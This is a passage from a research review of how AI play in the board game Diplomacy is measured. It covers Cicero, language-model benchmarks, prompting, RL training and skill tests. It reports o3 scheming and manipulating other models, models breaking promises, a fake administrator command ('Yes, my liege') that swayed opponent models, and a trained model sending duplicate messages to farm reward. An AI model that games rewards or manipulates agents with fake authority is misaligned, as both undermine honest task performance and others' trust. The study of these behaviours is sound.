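To compare words with actions, the team asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and logged Cicero's plans as well. A program then translated the messages into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that sets out who intends to do what in a form a computer can check. This gave the team two measures:

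- A broken commitment is an order that a player promised in a message but did not give.
- A successful persuasion is an order that another player suggested, that was missing from the recipient's original plan, and that the recipient then gave.

Suppose Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. If Germany then moves to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees but attacks Norway, it has broken a commitment.

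| | People to people | People to Cicero | Cicero to people | Cicero to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2,276 | 5,151 | 6,960 | 13,319 |
| Lies, according to the sender | 2.0% | 5.3% | – | – |
| Lies, according to the recipient | 7.1% | – | 14.4% | – |
| Broken commitments | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Success rate of persuasion attempts | 21.1% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. They also broke more commitments than Cicero did, though that difference is less certain. When experts checked about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments flagged by the detection program were real. The program also wrongly flagged 0.4% of honest messages, which is not far below Cicero's total rate of broken commitments. It was more accurate on persuasion, where 81% of the cases it flagged were real.

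People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, but they were poor judges, correctly identifying only five lies in the 2,276 messages they received from other people. Cicero kept its commitments at least as well as people did, and most of its messages matched its plans in Meta's own test. These results don't support the harsher view of Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, who called Cicero's messages "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing (quoted in Lee, 2024, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*).

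The paper reports that people lied to Cicero in 3.7% of their messages and to other people in 0.6%. Both figures are shares of all 7,395 messages that people sent, but people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Dividing by the number of messages sent to each gives the 5.3% and 2.0% in the table, so people lied to Cicero between two and three times as often as they lied to each other, not six times.

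Even that comparison may be misleading. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 842 lies among 17,289 messages in 12 games between people, or 4.9%. So people lied to Cicero about as often as people lie in ordinary games, but were unusually honest with each other, perhaps because they saw the few other humans at the table as natural allies. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they had different players and defined a lie slightly differently.

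### Games with limited messages

The team also ran 180 games with Cicero in all seven seats. In each game, three randomly chosen seats could send messages and the other four could not. In 60 of the games, the three seats sent Cicero's normal messages. In another 60, they could send only messages about game actions. In the remaining 60, they sent random messages from old games with the same sender, recipient and year, which imitated negotiation without its content.

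The team then estimated how much the assigned power and the type of message each affected the final number of centres. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). The most successful type of message, limited to game actions, added only 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), and no type did significantly better than random.

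This doesn't rule out a modest effect, since 0.9 centres is almost a fifth of the 4.9 that an average power holds. No people took part, which is a bigger limitation and one that Lee doesn't mention in describing these games. Copies of Cicero rarely change their plans in response to each other's suggestions, so taking the suggestions away should make little difference. They also plan in the same way, so they may be able to coordinate without talking. People are easier to persuade, and they can take offence or hold a grudge, so Cicero's messages could matter more in games against them.

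### Tactics or negotiation

The team concludes that Cicero wins mainly through its moves. Cicero was less persuasive than the people it played and still finished well ahead of them, so better persuasion is unlikely to explain its lead. Results from no-press games support this conclusion, since SearchBot and Diplodocus did about as well against people as Cicero did, without sending any messages. But no player could send messages in those games. A silent player would have a harder time in a full-press game, because its six rivals could agree to attack it.

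A high average score is therefore weak evidence of skill at negotiation. Cicero's messages may still have been useful, because the team's measures cover only part of what negotiation does. A message that reassures a neighbour who was already planning to keep the peace changes no orders, so it doesn't count as persuasion. Cicero also tends to ask for moves that the other player is likely to make anyway, and these requests can't count either. It sent about 205 messages per seat per game, compared with 107 for human players, so it had more chances to persuade someone.

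The measures also miss Cicero's silences and excuses, which Markus Zijlstra described in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, because neither breaks a promise about a move. Zijlstra also gives a strategic reason for Cicero's honesty: each lie makes other players less likely to trust the liar. The paper treats deception as one of the skills needed to master Diplomacy, but a low rate of lying may be good negotiation.

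The players knew that an AI was present, so they may have ignored suggestions from a suspected machine that they would have accepted from a person. In a survey after the games, players agreed in 45% of responses that the human players had communicated transparently, but in only 17% that the AI players had. Cicero's 10.9% persuasion success rate therefore reflects both the quality of its messages and how people felt about the sender. Cicero might have been more persuasive in the league, where nobody had told the players about it.

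It is unclear how well people could identify Cicero. The team scored their guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of AIs that players found with the share of their accusations that were correct. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, which the team takes as evidence that Cicero can no longer pass as human once players know such agents exist. But about two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero, so if the F-score measures success at finding Cicero, a player who accused everyone would have scored about 0.8. People who had played against Cicero before did better than first-timers, which suggests that the scores partly reflect real skill.

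Players who knew about the AI could also have lowered Cicero's score by joining forces against it. Cicero still won most of the 24 games, so its success doesn't depend entirely on secrecy. But each game had only two to four people, so a human alliance would have been much weaker than the six-player alliance that could form against a single known AI.

The league measured Cicero's score against six people who had no particular reason to suspect it, a condition required for measuring a gap in average score. But nobody recorded what those people planned before Cicero wrote to them, so the league results can't show whether Cicero's messages changed their minds. The controlled games can show this, but they are less natural.

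An experiment combining the two would place one Cicero among six people and vary only whether its messages were normal, restricted or absent. The paper's appendix proposes a similar experiment of 5 to 10 games against people, in which Cicero's messages would mostly be limited to its intended moves. Neither of the team's follow-up studies described below reports such games.

### Cicero as an adviser

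In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) gave people Cicero's advice while they played Diplomacy. Their system, Pholus, runs Cicero for the power a player controls, but shows its moves and messages to the player as suggestions. It updates the suggestions whenever the player sends a message.

The study had 12 games and 41 players. The novices came from university board game clubs, had never played Diplomacy and didn't know the rules. The veterans came from Diplomacy websites and tournaments. Two to five people played in each game alongside Cicero. Every turn, the software randomly gave each person no advice, move suggestions, message suggestions, or both kinds of suggestions.

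| | Novices | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of move suggestions accepted | 32.6% | 6.4% |
| Share of message suggestions accepted | 6.3% | 3.4% |

Gu and colleagues estimated how each kind of advice affected the number of centres a player gained or lost in a turn. Move advice helped slightly, message advice alone made results worse, and the two together helped most. The effects were small. Having no advice lowered a player's result by about 0.05 centres a turn, which would add up to 0.7 centres over 14 turns.

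These results fit the view that Cicero's strength is in its moves. They also suggest that its messages may help when combined with good moves, but the evidence is weak because players accepted so few of them. In one game, the player controlling Italy had just taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested deflecting with replies such as "I thought you were lying". The player ignored this, persuaded Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, and kept the city.

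Gu and colleagues conclude from their statistical model that advice brought novices up to the level of veterans, with a chance of beating them. They don't report average scores for the two groups. The direct results are encouraging but few. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one novice was eliminated, although three or four players usually are. In the other four games, the novices gained centres. Because the advice changed from turn to turn, a player could carry an idea from an advised turn into one without advice, which would make the advice look less useful than it was.

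Cicero itself won 8 of the 12 games. If the 41 players each filled one seat, Cicero held 43 of the 84 seats and would have won about six games by chance. Its lead was therefore smaller than in the earlier 24 games. The advice may have helped people narrow the gap, but 12 games are too few to tell.

The other follow-up, *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's judgement of positions to detect lies. For each proposal that one person made to another, Wongkamjan and colleagues used Cicero's estimates of future scores to calculate three quantities:

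- how much the recipient would gain by accepting, if the sender kept the promise
- how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it
- how much the sender would gain by fooling the recipient

A small neural network combined these numbers with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies, it caught 19 of the lies and wrongly flagged one truthful message. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model, flagged 45.5% of the messages as lies when asked to judge them directly, and fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector only on messages from past games, so its effect on a player's score is unknown.

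## Benchmarks in which language models play one another

Playing language models against each other is cheaper and faster than finding six people for every game. These benchmarks can show that one model plays better than another under the same conditions. No person played in the games, and the organisers don't report what one would have scored, so none of the benchmarks has a human score for comparison.

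### Two ways to fill the seats

In a mixed-table benchmark, seven different models share a board, which is close to an ordinary game. Strong models can ally with each other, or the rest can unite against the leader, and playing well includes coping with these alliances. But every result depends on the opponents, so a middling model will look good against six weak ones. It also depends on which power the model plays. In the all-Cicero games, France had a 2.8-centre advantage over Russia.

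Organisers can even out the differences between seats by rotating the models through them. Seven games can give seven models one turn in each seat, but one game per seat is very little evidence, and adding an eighth model changes the opponents the others face.

A fixed-opponent benchmark gives every tested model the same country and the same opponents, so any difference in average score between two models must come from the models, their prompts or luck. New models can be tested later without replaying the old games. The drawback is that the tested model never has to ally with a strong rival or resist one. All six opponents also have the same habits, so a model that finds one weakness can exploit it against all of them.

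Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much the choice of opponent can matter. It scored almost the same as OpenAI's o3 on the fixed-opponent benchmark that Duffy and colleagues built, but it behaved very differently in two games they describe. As France, it demanded that Italy, played by the much weaker Devstral-Small, withdraw under threat, and it invaded even after Italy complied. As Turkey, it faced a Russia played by o3, which demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although it could have defended the city. Russia took Constantinople, moved on to Ankara and had eliminated Turkey by the end of 1905. Shortly before its elimination, Kimi-K2 passed Russia information about Italy's plans.

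Duffy and colleagues picked these games as illustrations, so the games don't prove that Kimi-K2 would usually lose to o3. But they are a reason not to assume that two models with equal scores against weak opponents would be evenly matched.

### AI Diplomacy

Every, a media and software company, launched AI Diplomacy, in which different language models play in the same game, on 5 June 2025 and streamed the games live. The 18 models ranged from o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to smaller ones such as Gemma 3. Before each set of orders, a model could send up to five messages, privately or to the whole table. Only o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro won any of the 15 games.

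Fifteen games have 105 seats, which is fewer than six per model if the organisers shared them out evenly. If all the models were equally good and every game had a winner, a model that played six games would still have about a 40% chance of winning none. A lack of wins is therefore weak evidence about any one of the other 16 models. The fact that the same two models took all the wins is stronger evidence of a difference in skill.

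The results also reflect how willing each model was to betray its allies. Alex Duffy, who built the project, wrote that o3 schemed and manipulated other models, while Anthropic's Claude models often stubbornly chose peace over victory. A model that won't attack an ally will rarely reach 18 centres, so its low score would be a poor guide to its tactical skill.

### How the board becomes text

The first version of AI Diplomacy barely worked. In *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, Duffy (2025) recounts that the team gave the models tables of every territory, unit and possible move, in lists that grew longer each turn. Games froze, and the models chose random actions, many of them illegal. Sam Paech, an AI researcher on the project, then asked whether the team could play the game from that description. They couldn't, so they rewrote it as plain summaries of who controlled what, which territories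 connected and which moves mattered. They also had each model score its relationship with every other power from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally).

The published harness grew out of this work. Each turn has three rounds of negotiation, and all seven models write their messages at the same time, so a reply has to wait for the next round. Each model then summarises what it has agreed and whether it intends to keep its word, and updates its goals and relationships. The prompt includes a warning that the model won't see the full conversation when it writes its orders. A model that negotiates well but summarises badly can therefore forget a deal before acting on it. Cicero's design did not have this problem.

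The harness lists nearby enemies and supply centres, which spares a model some of the map-reading that a person has to do. But both printed examples of these lists seem to contain a mistake. The one for an Italian army in Venice includes Tyrolia as an uncontrolled supply centre, although Tyrolia isn't a supply centre. The one for a Russian fleet in Sevastopol on the opening turn leaves out Rumania, an unclaimed centre next door. The mistakes may be only in the figures, but if the software made them too, they would have misled every model that relied on the lists.

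### France against six copies of Devstral-Small

Testing one model on Duffy and colleagues' fixed-opponent benchmark cost between $15 and $250, which helps explain why each model played only 20 games. Every game was against Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and ended no later than game year 1925.

The published results are Game Scores with the years counted from 1900, so surviving to 1925 with ten centres gives 35 instead of 1935. A winner is scored as if it had survived to the limit, so a win with 18 centres in 1920, five years before the limit, gives 25 + 18 + 5 = 48. The table also gives each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

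| Model playing France | Score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
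| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The ± figures are probably 95% confidence intervals, since treating them that way reproduces the paper's p-value of 0.79 for o3 against Kimi-K2. If so, the benchmark can't reliably separate the top six models. If o3 and Llama 3.3 70B were equally good, a difference as large as theirs would appear about 13% of the time. The difference between o3 and Qwen3-235B is much harder to explain by chance, and the bottom five models are clearly weaker than the top six.

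Duffy and colleagues conclude that performance rises with model size, but the relationship is only rough. Llama 3.3 70B, which they class as small, outscored Command A, a medium model in their classification, and Qwen3-235B, a large one. Scores correlate with Chatbot Arena ratings at 0.65, so the ratings account for a little over 40% of the variation in scores. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, whereas a September 2026 comparison includes OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra.

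Very different results can produce the same score. An average of 41.2 could come from 20 games that all ended in 1925 with France on about 16 centres, or from eight wins in 1920 and twelve games that ended with France on about 12 centres. Sum-of-squares scoring would score these two records differently, so 41.2 cannot be converted into a figure comparable to Cicero's 25.8%.

Every score also reflects France's advantages. A model that always survived with 4.9 centres, the average for a power, would score 29.9, slightly more than Gemma 3 12B. But France usually does better than the average power, so the fair comparison would be Devstral-Small's own score as France against six copies of itself, which the published table doesn't include.

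### How much of a score comes from the prompt

Models in the harness often told their units to hold still, which rarely wins centres. In the base version of the game, many of the smaller models gave hold orders more than half the time. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive sets of instructions to discourage this. Before the changes, 58.9% of Mistral Small's orders were holds. The share fell to 45.8% when the researchers instructed it to support its own attacks first, and to 40.8% when they added that nearly every hold was a wasted turn. It fell to 24.1% with the last set, in which they wrote that holding never wins and called the model's units "conquistadors, not castle guards".

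The same version raised Devstral-Small's wins from 3 in 10 to 9 in 10 and nearly doubled the number of centres the model captured. If the prompts made no difference, an increase in wins that large would occur only about 2% of the time.

The main benchmark used simpler prompts. Duffy and colleagues say they kept instructions to a minimum to avoid biasing the models, but the baseline prompts, which their appendix describes as the product of months of optimisation, tell each power to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds. The order-writing prompt adds that anything less than 18 centres is not enough. The benchmark scores therefore show how the models play when strongly pushed to attack, and a model that naturally prefers peace might play quite differently without that push.

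Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in the same harness. They had an untrained Qwen3 model play France with the standard prompt, then with a prompt that also described ten behaviours they had found in a version trained on Diplomacy. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. The added text would have lifted Qwen3 above o3 in the main benchmark if the two studies used the same settings, which they may not have.

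The evidence for this rise is weaker than it looks. Yan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.006 from ten games with each prompt. If their ± figures are standard deviations, that p-value fits 20 games per prompt, and ten would give about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a live online league, comes closer to isolating the effect of the prompt. Anthropic's Claude plays all seven powers, and each entrant submits only a strategy prompt. The software assigns seats and hides entrants' names, so an entrant can't instruct Claude to help a friend's entry. In October 2026, the league table's seven entries were rated from 850 to 1,158. If these ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the top entry should finish ahead of the bottom one about 85% of the time.

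The score of 41.2 is therefore for o3 with those prompts, three rounds of negotiation and that description of the board. Rankings that leave out such details are hard to use. CodeSOTA, for example, ranks 15 models in its *Diplomacy Arena*, with Gemini 3 Pro first, but doesn't explain who the opponents were or what the scores measure.

### Replaying a single turn

Full games are an inefficient way to test a prompt because many other things can change the result. Duffy and colleagues therefore developed Critical State Analysis, which saves a position from a game and replays that turn 30 to 120 times under different conditions. This uses about an eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would.

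They used it to find out why models wrote so many unsuccessful orders. With Devstral-Small playing every power, three changes helped:

- repeating the legal moves in a short list after the longer description
- explaining support orders and giving 12 examples
- leaving out the orders from earlier turns, which the model tended to copy

Combining all three worked best. Oddly, explaining support orders hardly improved them, and most of the gain was in ordinary moves. An order counts as successful here if it worked, even if it was unwise, so a prompt that makes orders succeed more often may still lead to a bad plan. Only full games can show whether it does.

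The team also used the method to test persuasion. In a position from Spring 1920, all the other powers considered Turkey an enemy, and Turkey had one turn of negotiation to change their minds. Mistral Small played the six other powers, and three models took turns as Turkey. Lies changed a power's attitude 11% of the time, while a fake administrator's command to obey and answer "Yes, my liege" did so 31% of the time. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy had little effect.

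A person would probably ignore the fake command. The benchmark doesn't encourage this trick, but its six opponents are all copies of a similar small model from the same company, so skill at persuading them may not carry over to people.

A model that writes orders poorly can also look dishonest. Duffy and colleagues used one copy of GPT-4o to identify the promises a model made as France and another to check them against the model's next orders. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 51.2%. All four models they tracked broke about two-thirds or more of their promises to support another unit, but fewer than a third of their promises to stay neutral.

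The paper suggests that the models understood the strategic disadvantage of each kind of promise, but at least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it must write a correct support order, and the models often got these wrong. The checking prompt counted a failure to give promised support as a broken promise, so mistaken orders could have raised the rate of broken support promises. These percentages also aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.8% rate of broken commitments to people, which is a share of all messages, not of promises.

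### Training models on Diplomacy

Most of the models in these benchmarks are general-purpose, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to repeat whatever earned good results, makes it harder to say which models belong in that category. *DipLLM* is clearly a purpose-built agent, because it was fine-tuned only to choose moves in no-press games. The model that Yan and colleagues studied is less easy to classify.

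They started with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight chat model from Alibaba, and had it play full-press games in groups of 16 that began from the same conditions. For each game, they calculated

- advantage = the game's reward − average reward of its group

Training then made the choices from games with a positive advantage more likely and those from games with a negative advantage less likely. If a group averaged 4 points, training would reinforce the model's choices in a game that scored 7 and discourage its choices in a game that scored 2.

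The model earned 1 point for each centre it gained, lost 1 for each centre it lost, and earned a bonus of 0.2 for each centre above its starting number. It also earned 0.02 for each message it sent during a movement phase and lost 0.1 for each badly formed command. Games stopped after ten phases, or two to three game years, so the training rewarded fast early growth and could not teach the model how to finish a long game.

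*Diplomacy RL*, Good Start Labs' documentation for a model trained with the same settings, gives the results of one such run. The model played France against six copies of xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Over 25 rounds of training, its average rose from 3.93 centres to 4.87, and its reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01.

That is a much bigger rise than the gain in centres would suggest, and messages may be responsible for part of it. If 4.87 is the average number of centres at the end of the game, centres can account for at most about 5.6 of the 7.01 points. The remaining 1.4 would take at least 70 messages a game. Yan and colleagues found that their model had learned to send duplicate messages for the reward. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Good Start Labs warns that the figures are training rewards and not a benchmark, since it never tested the model on separate games.

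Some of the learning had little to do with Diplomacy. Yan and colleagues compared a successful run with one that stopped improving, and traced the difference to a single command. Only the model in the successful run learned how to tell the software that it had finished its turn. A model can therefore raise its score by learning to use the software, without getting better at negotiation or tactics.

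The trained Qwen3 is no longer strictly a general-purpose model, since it has practised Diplomacy in thousands of games. But it can still do everything else a chat model does, and the practice may help with other tasks. *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the model improved by more than 10% on other games, including the card game Hanabi, and did better on tests of customer support and industrial maintenance. Duffy has a commercial interest in this claim, because he runs Good Start Labs, which produces training data from games for the leading AI developers, according to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025).

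If those developers use such data, future chat models may have had a lot of Diplomacy practice that outsiders can't see. There is no public evidence that any of the models in Duffy and colleagues' table had such practice. If later models score higher, the cause could be better general reasoning or more practice at this game, and outsiders can't tell which from the score alone.

### The missing human score

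When AI Diplomacy appeared on the website Product Hunt, a visitor asked how well the models would do against a human player and was told that the team would try to launch that next. An early version of Duffy and colleagues' paper also listed play against humans as future work.

The fixed-opponent benchmark would be fairly easy to extend to human players. A person could play France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, with the same rounds of negotiation and the same 1925 limit. Gray and colleagues did something similar when they had two tournament champions play against six copies of SearchBot. Experts' scores would show how o3's 41.2 compares with skilled human play, and beginners' scores would show whether the weaker models play better than someone who has just learned the rules.

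Having people play the same 20 games would still only compare them with models at beating Devstral-Small. A person might do worse than o3 from losing patience with 20 long games against a weak program, or do better by spotting a flaw that all six opponents share. Researchers would have to put people in the other six seats to find out how a model fares against people who remember its lies and can agree among themselves to stop it.

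## Human and model performance on separate parts of the game

A full game of Diplomacy requires several skills, including reading the map, coordinating units, negotiating and guessing what the other six players will do. Testing one skill at a time is cheaper than running full games, and researchers can often use records of human play instead of recruiting players.

### Conquering a map that doesn't fight back

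*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on planning puzzles, board games and Diplomacy. In its simplest Diplomacy task, the model plays France with no negotiation, and the other six powers never move or build. The game stops after 20 game years if France hasn't won.

France starts with three centres and can take the 12 unowned ones unopposed, which brings it to 15. To reach 18, it must take at least three from other powers, whose units begin the game on their home centres. Those units never attack or support each other, so France needs only one supporting unit to win each fight by 2 to 1. The task tests whether a player can read the map and coordinate two units, without having to guess what opponents will do.

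| Player | Final centres | Years to win |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 20 | 7 |
| Human | 20 | 8 |
| o1 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | Did not win |
| GPT-4-turbo | 14 | Did not win |
| o3-mini | 13 | Did not win |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | Did not win |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | Did not win |
| o1-mini | 8 | Did not win |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | Did not win |

Six of the seven models that failed to win finished with 14 centres or fewer, a total they could have reached without winning a fight. Yao and colleagues also tested models on board positions. Nearly all could tell which provinces a power controlled and which were adjacent. They did much worse when asked which territories France could attack and how much support each attack needed.

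The human result is hard to interpret because the table has only one entry, labelled "human", and doesn't give the player's experience or show how much results vary between people. A beginner and a champion could probably both beat opponents that never move, but at different speeds. The one-year difference between o1-preview and this person is therefore weak evidence of how the model compares with people in general. The usual scoring systems also wouldn't show this difference, because they give every solo win 100%, whether it takes 7 years or 16.

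These results are out of date, since all the models are from 2024 or early 2025. Better prompts might have changed the results even at the time, as they later did for Devstral-Small.

### Strong planners that did worse when they could talk

In a second set of games, Yao and colleagues divided all seven powers among two to five models. They ran each line-up once without negotiation and once with it. The table gives the total number of supply centres the tested model held at the end, across all the powers it controlled.

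| Powers controlled | o1, silent | o1, negotiating | GPT-4o, silent | GPT-4o, negotiating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Russia, Turkey | 27 | 15 | 22 | 18 |
| Russia, Turkey | 20 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Russia | 17 | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| Germany | 15 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

OpenAI's o1 finished with far fewer centres whenever it could negotiate, while GPT-4o usually finished with more. The paper suggests that intense social interaction disrupts the planning of otherwise capable models.

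o1 may instead have attacked less because it was getting along with its neighbours, which is what Duffy and colleagues suspected of its successor, o3. Over the four line-ups, o1 made 141 attacks without negotiation, and 52% of them succeeded. With negotiation it made only 45, but 80% succeeded. If its planning had broken down, its orders would probably have been worse. In a separate negotiation test, o1 also sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, the highest ratio of the six models. With one game per condition, luck could also account for much of the difference between playing with and without negotiation.

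In the separate test, six models shared the seven powers for up to 20 game years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then labelled 1,864 of their messages for qualities such as whether a proposal benefited both sides. The researchers also labelled 5% of the messages themselves and agreed with Claude on 91% to 100% of them, depending on the quality being labelled.

By these labels, other models accepted 67% of o1's proposals and 37% of GPT-4o's. A proposal could count as accepted if the recipient agreed to it in a later message or didn't contest it. This is much easier to achieve than getting someone to change a planned order, so the 67% can't be compared with the persuasion rates from the games with Cicero.

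Yao and colleagues conclude that most models lack the flexibility of skilled human negotiators. That may be true, but their Diplomacy measurements include no human negotiators. They compare the social skill of models and humans only in Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

### How people and models negotiate

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, had far more human data. They studied 4,000 webDiplomacy games that the site's administrator had chosen because at least four players in each had a reasonable record. This meant, among other things, more than five games, more than one win and a win rate above 5%. The human baseline is therefore closer to a regular player than to an expert.

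The study classifies messages by eight tactics, based on Aristotle's division of rhetoric into appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, labeled each message yes or no for every tactic, so one message can count under several.

To check this method, three of the authors labelled 128 messages from another set of human games. Agreement between them averaged 0.68 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so even they often disagreed. The language models tested as labellers agreed moderately with the authors on average, and crowd workers agreed less. Apologies and compliments were easy to identify, but personal thoughts were difficult.

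Li and colleagues then compared each player's use of the tactics with the centres that player gained or lost in the same year. The last column comes from a regression that also accounts for how much the player wrote.

| Tactic | What the message does | Correlation with centres gained | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game move | Discusses or proposes a move | 0.24 | +0.54 |
| Rapport | Builds trust | 0.20 | +0.41 |
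| Sharing information | Passes on news about a third player | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | Explains or justifies a move | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apology | Expresses regret | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliment | Praises the recipient | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| Reassurance | Supports the recipient's confidence | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | Shares feelings or opinions | 0.13 | −0.05 |

All eight tactics correlate positively but weakly with gaining centres, and even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Players who write more use more of every tactic, and after adjusting for this, only discussing moves and building rapport have a clearly positive effect. Using the tactics and message lengths together, the researchers could correctly predict whether a player would gain centres about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

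Eventual winners also negotiated more than losers with the same number of centres. At five centres, the difference was about 60%. This doesn't prove that negotiating more helps a player win, because a player with a reliable ally has both more to discuss and a better chance of winning.

For the comparison with models, Li and colleagues took 1,000 negotiations from the human games. Each model read the conversation, the board and the previous orders, then wrote a reply as one of the two players. The researchers calculated how often people and models used each tactic per sentence and combined the differences into a single distance:

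- distance = √(sum of (model's rate − human rate)² over the eight tactics)

If a model's rate is 0.04 higher than people's for game moves, 0.03 lower for rapport and the same for the rest, its distance from people is √(0.04² + 0.03²), or 0.05.

Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, came closest to people. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was the farthest from them. It often expressed confidence in an alliance without proposing any orders. All three models differed from people in how they used reassurance and personal thoughts, and unlike people, they rarely joked, teased or hedged.

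Part of this gap may come from message length. A tactic counts once if it appears anywhere in a player's messages for a turn, and the score is that count divided by the number of sentences. A person who proposes a move in one sentence scores 1 for game moves, while a model that makes the same proposal in four sentences scores 0.25.

A smaller distance from human players also doesn't necessarily mean better play. Reassurance and personal thoughts, two of the tactics on which all three models differed from people, had negative adjusted effects on supply centres, so a model that copied people more closely on them could sound more human without playing better.

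Li and colleagues tried to make the models more like human players by fine-tuning them on 18,420 human messages from turns in which centre counts rose. All three became more human-like, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. Their choice of words changed less consistently, and Magistral's vocabulary for reasoning and credibility became slightly less human-like.

A fine-tuned model's writing style can reveal little about its skill. In one message, a model warmly agrees to a joint plan and offers to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg, though neither unit could get there in one turn. The models didn't play any games in the study, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning would win them more centres. The study also tested only small models, which may negotiate quite differently from the largest ones.

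### Predicting the next board

Good moves depend on good guesses about everyone else's. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested this skill on human no-press games from webDiplomacy. They gave a model the current board and asked it to write out the next one, in two versions:

- With all players' orders, the model only has to work out what happens when they are carried out together.
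- With one player's orders, it must also guess what everyone else will do.

A prediction counts as correct only if every unit and every centre is right. The table gives the percentage of boards predicted correctly across 1,000 test positions, and the same percentage for movement turns alone, since retreats and builds are easier to predict. The "literal" row shows the results of a simple program that assumes every order it reads will succeed and all other units will stay put.

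| Predictor | All orders | One player's orders | All orders, movement turns | One player's orders, movement turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, 20,000 training examples | 65.1% | 20.8% | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, 320,000 training examples | 93.8% | 24.4% | 87.7% | 1.9% |
| Literal | 51.1% | 7.7% | 4.8% | 1.9% |

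With enough training, Qwen3-8B learned to work out the result of known orders very well. The same training barely helped it predict movement turns when it had to guess the other players' orders. No model did better on that task than the program that assumes everyone else stands still.

The two GPT-6 models are general-purpose and much newer than those in the other studies, but the test didn't show them at their best. They ran at a low reasoning setting without a map or a list of legal orders, both of which would have helped them work out the results of moves.

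Predicting a whole board correctly is also very hard. A model with an independent 90% chance of predicting each of 20 opposing units would get all 20 right only 12% of the time. Ni and colleagues therefore also measured how many individual orders the models predicted correctly. GPT-6-Sol got 20.7% right, slightly less than the 22.6% from always choosing a unit's most common order. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B got 30.7%, and DipNet, the early agent trained to imitate human players, got 45.9%.

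Reading the players' messages hardly improved GPT-6-Sol's predictions. In a separate test on games with negotiation, it correctly predicted 8.9% of boards without messages, 10.2% when the researchers blanked out the messages' text, and 11.1% with the full messages, so the text added only 0.9 percentage points. In 44% of the cases there were no messages, which limited how much they could help.

People played the games in the study, but nobody asked people to predict the moves, so there is no human baseline. Human players surprise each other and sometimes vary their moves on purpose, so no predictor could get close to 100%. Without human scores, it is unclear whether 20.7% is far below what an experienced player would achieve or not very far below it. A simple test would be to show experienced players the same positions, ask them to predict the other players' orders, and count how many they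 get right.

### How one wrong guess loses a centre

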